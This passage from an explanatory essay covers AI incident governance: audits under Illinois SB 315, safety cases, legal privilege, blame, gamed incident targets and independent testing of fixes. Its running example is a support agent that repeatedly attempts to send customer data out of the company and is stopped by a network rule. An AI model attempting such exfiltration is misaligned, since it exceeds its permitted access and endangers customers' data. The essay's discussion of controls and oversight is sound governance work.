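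Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) expects more from these audits, including checks on whether measures to reduce risk work. What auditors can test will depend largely on how specific the frameworks are. If a developer commits to a closure criterion for every corrective action, its auditor can check whether each criterion was met. Auditors will also need methods from outside their profession, since standards written for company accounts are little help in estimating how often a model attempts a given action.

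Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord of 29 September 2026 with President Trump. The Associated Press reported that it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It could bring outside auditors into these companies before 2028, but it is voluntary, so a company that ignored it would not be breaking a law. For an incident report, the practical questions are whether the auditor can see the raw logs, run tests on the model and publish a disagreement.

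OpenAI proposed safety cases in the same month. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It has to support a decision about what the company does next, unlike an audit, which can check whether the company followed its procedures.

A safety case for the support agent might include the claim that customer data will not leave the company. One branch of the argument is that the agent rarely tries to send data out, and another is that the network rule stops it when it does. On 7 September, the wholesaler has good evidence for the second branch and incomplete evidence for the first. If the live check fails in November, the case can still rest on the rule alone, provided its author never used the model fix to excuse a weak test of the rule.

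A safety case's author wants to reach its conclusion, which weakens the case. Blocked attempts help correct for this because they are evidence against the claim that the agent rarely attempts disallowed actions. A reviewer should receive the full log of blocked attempts, including those the author considered irrelevant.

### Legal privilege

In the United States, legal privilege lets a company keep confidential communications with its lawyers out of court. After a serious incident, lawyers may therefore run the investigation and restrict who can read the findings. The engineers who need to repair the control may never see them, and the auditor may get only a summary.

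The companies have reason for concern. Cooley warns that audit reports can become roadmaps for regulators and that their findings may be used as evidence in investigations or lawsuits. It advises developers to review the role of legal privilege before their first audit. SB 315 limits the exposure somewhat because it creates no private right to sue and exempts certain information from public-records requests, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026).

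One remedy is to put the timeline, logs, test results and corrective actions in the incident report and the lawyers' advice in a separate memo. Privilege generally protects the advice but not the underlying facts, so the company loses less protection than it may think by separating them. The drawback is that an opponent in a lawsuit may obtain a clear account of what went wrong, including details such as five earlier attempts that nobody reported.

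### Blame

An engineer who expects punishment has reason to write "agent malfunction" and leave out that she switched off a rule for the weekend. The guidance in ISO/IEC 42001 recommends a channel for raising concerns that offers confidentiality or anonymity, protects people from reprisals, and has qualified staff with the power to investigate. SB 315 prohibits developers from retaliating against employees who disclose violations, and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel.

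Anonymous reports are harder to investigate because nobody can ask the author a follow-up question. A promise never to punish anyone would also protect a manager who ignores the same alert every week. The wholesaler could instead promise not to discipline staff who honestly report a mistake, and exclude anyone who conceals one or repeatedly ignores a rule. Staff will judge that promise by how the wholesaler treats the first person who relies on it.

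### Targets on incident counts

ISO/IEC 42001 requires senior managers to review trends in nonconformities and corrective actions. Those trends can easily become targets. If a support team's bonus depends on having fewer than five incidents a quarter, the team can get its count below five without any change in the agent's behavior, by combining several attempts into one report or raising the threshold for alerts.

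The AI Incident Database uses a leaderboard to encourage submissions, as Sidhu and colleagues describe. This suits a public archive that would otherwise miss events, but a similar scheme inside a company could fill the file with reports of trivial refusals.

A better target is the share of staged attempts that the team finds and reports. If the risk manager plants 60 in a quarter and the team reports 54, it scores 90 per cent, and hiding real attempts doesn't improve that score. However, somebody has to create the staged attempts and keep them secret, and the team spends time on harmless events. The team may also learn to recognise the staged attempts.

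### Developers who grade their own fixes

The person who wrote a new prompt is usually best able to test it but also most wants it to pass, so the specimen names someone else to test each action. Within one company, this takes little extra work, perhaps a few days of another engineer's time, though the tester may know too little about the agent to think of the awkward cases.

When the fix is to the model itself, the developer chooses the tests and which results to publish. The wholesaler's withheld situations are only a partial check. An outside evaluator could look further if the developer granted access, but this would cause delay and put trade secrets at some risk. SB 315 requires the auditor to be free of specified conflicts of interest, but the developer still hires the auditor. A regulator could appoint the auditor instead, though it would need to know which of the few qualified people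 had recently worked for the developer.

Internal auditors can also end up reviewing their own work. According to The IIA (2026), 34 per cent of heads of internal audit in a North American survey also ran their organisation's risk management programme in 2025. At the wholesaler, someone with both roles might approve the support agent's entry in the risk register and later audit it. The IIA calls for safeguards when these roles overlap. Protecht, which sells risk management software, replies that safeguards don't resolve every concern about self-review.

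A small company may have no internal auditor. It could pay an outside tester to check only the actions with the highest potential severity, and ask staff from another department to check the rest. For the support agent, the company would buy an independent test of the network rule first, because until the record limit works, that rule is the only control preventing an attempt from reaching 4,200 customers' data.
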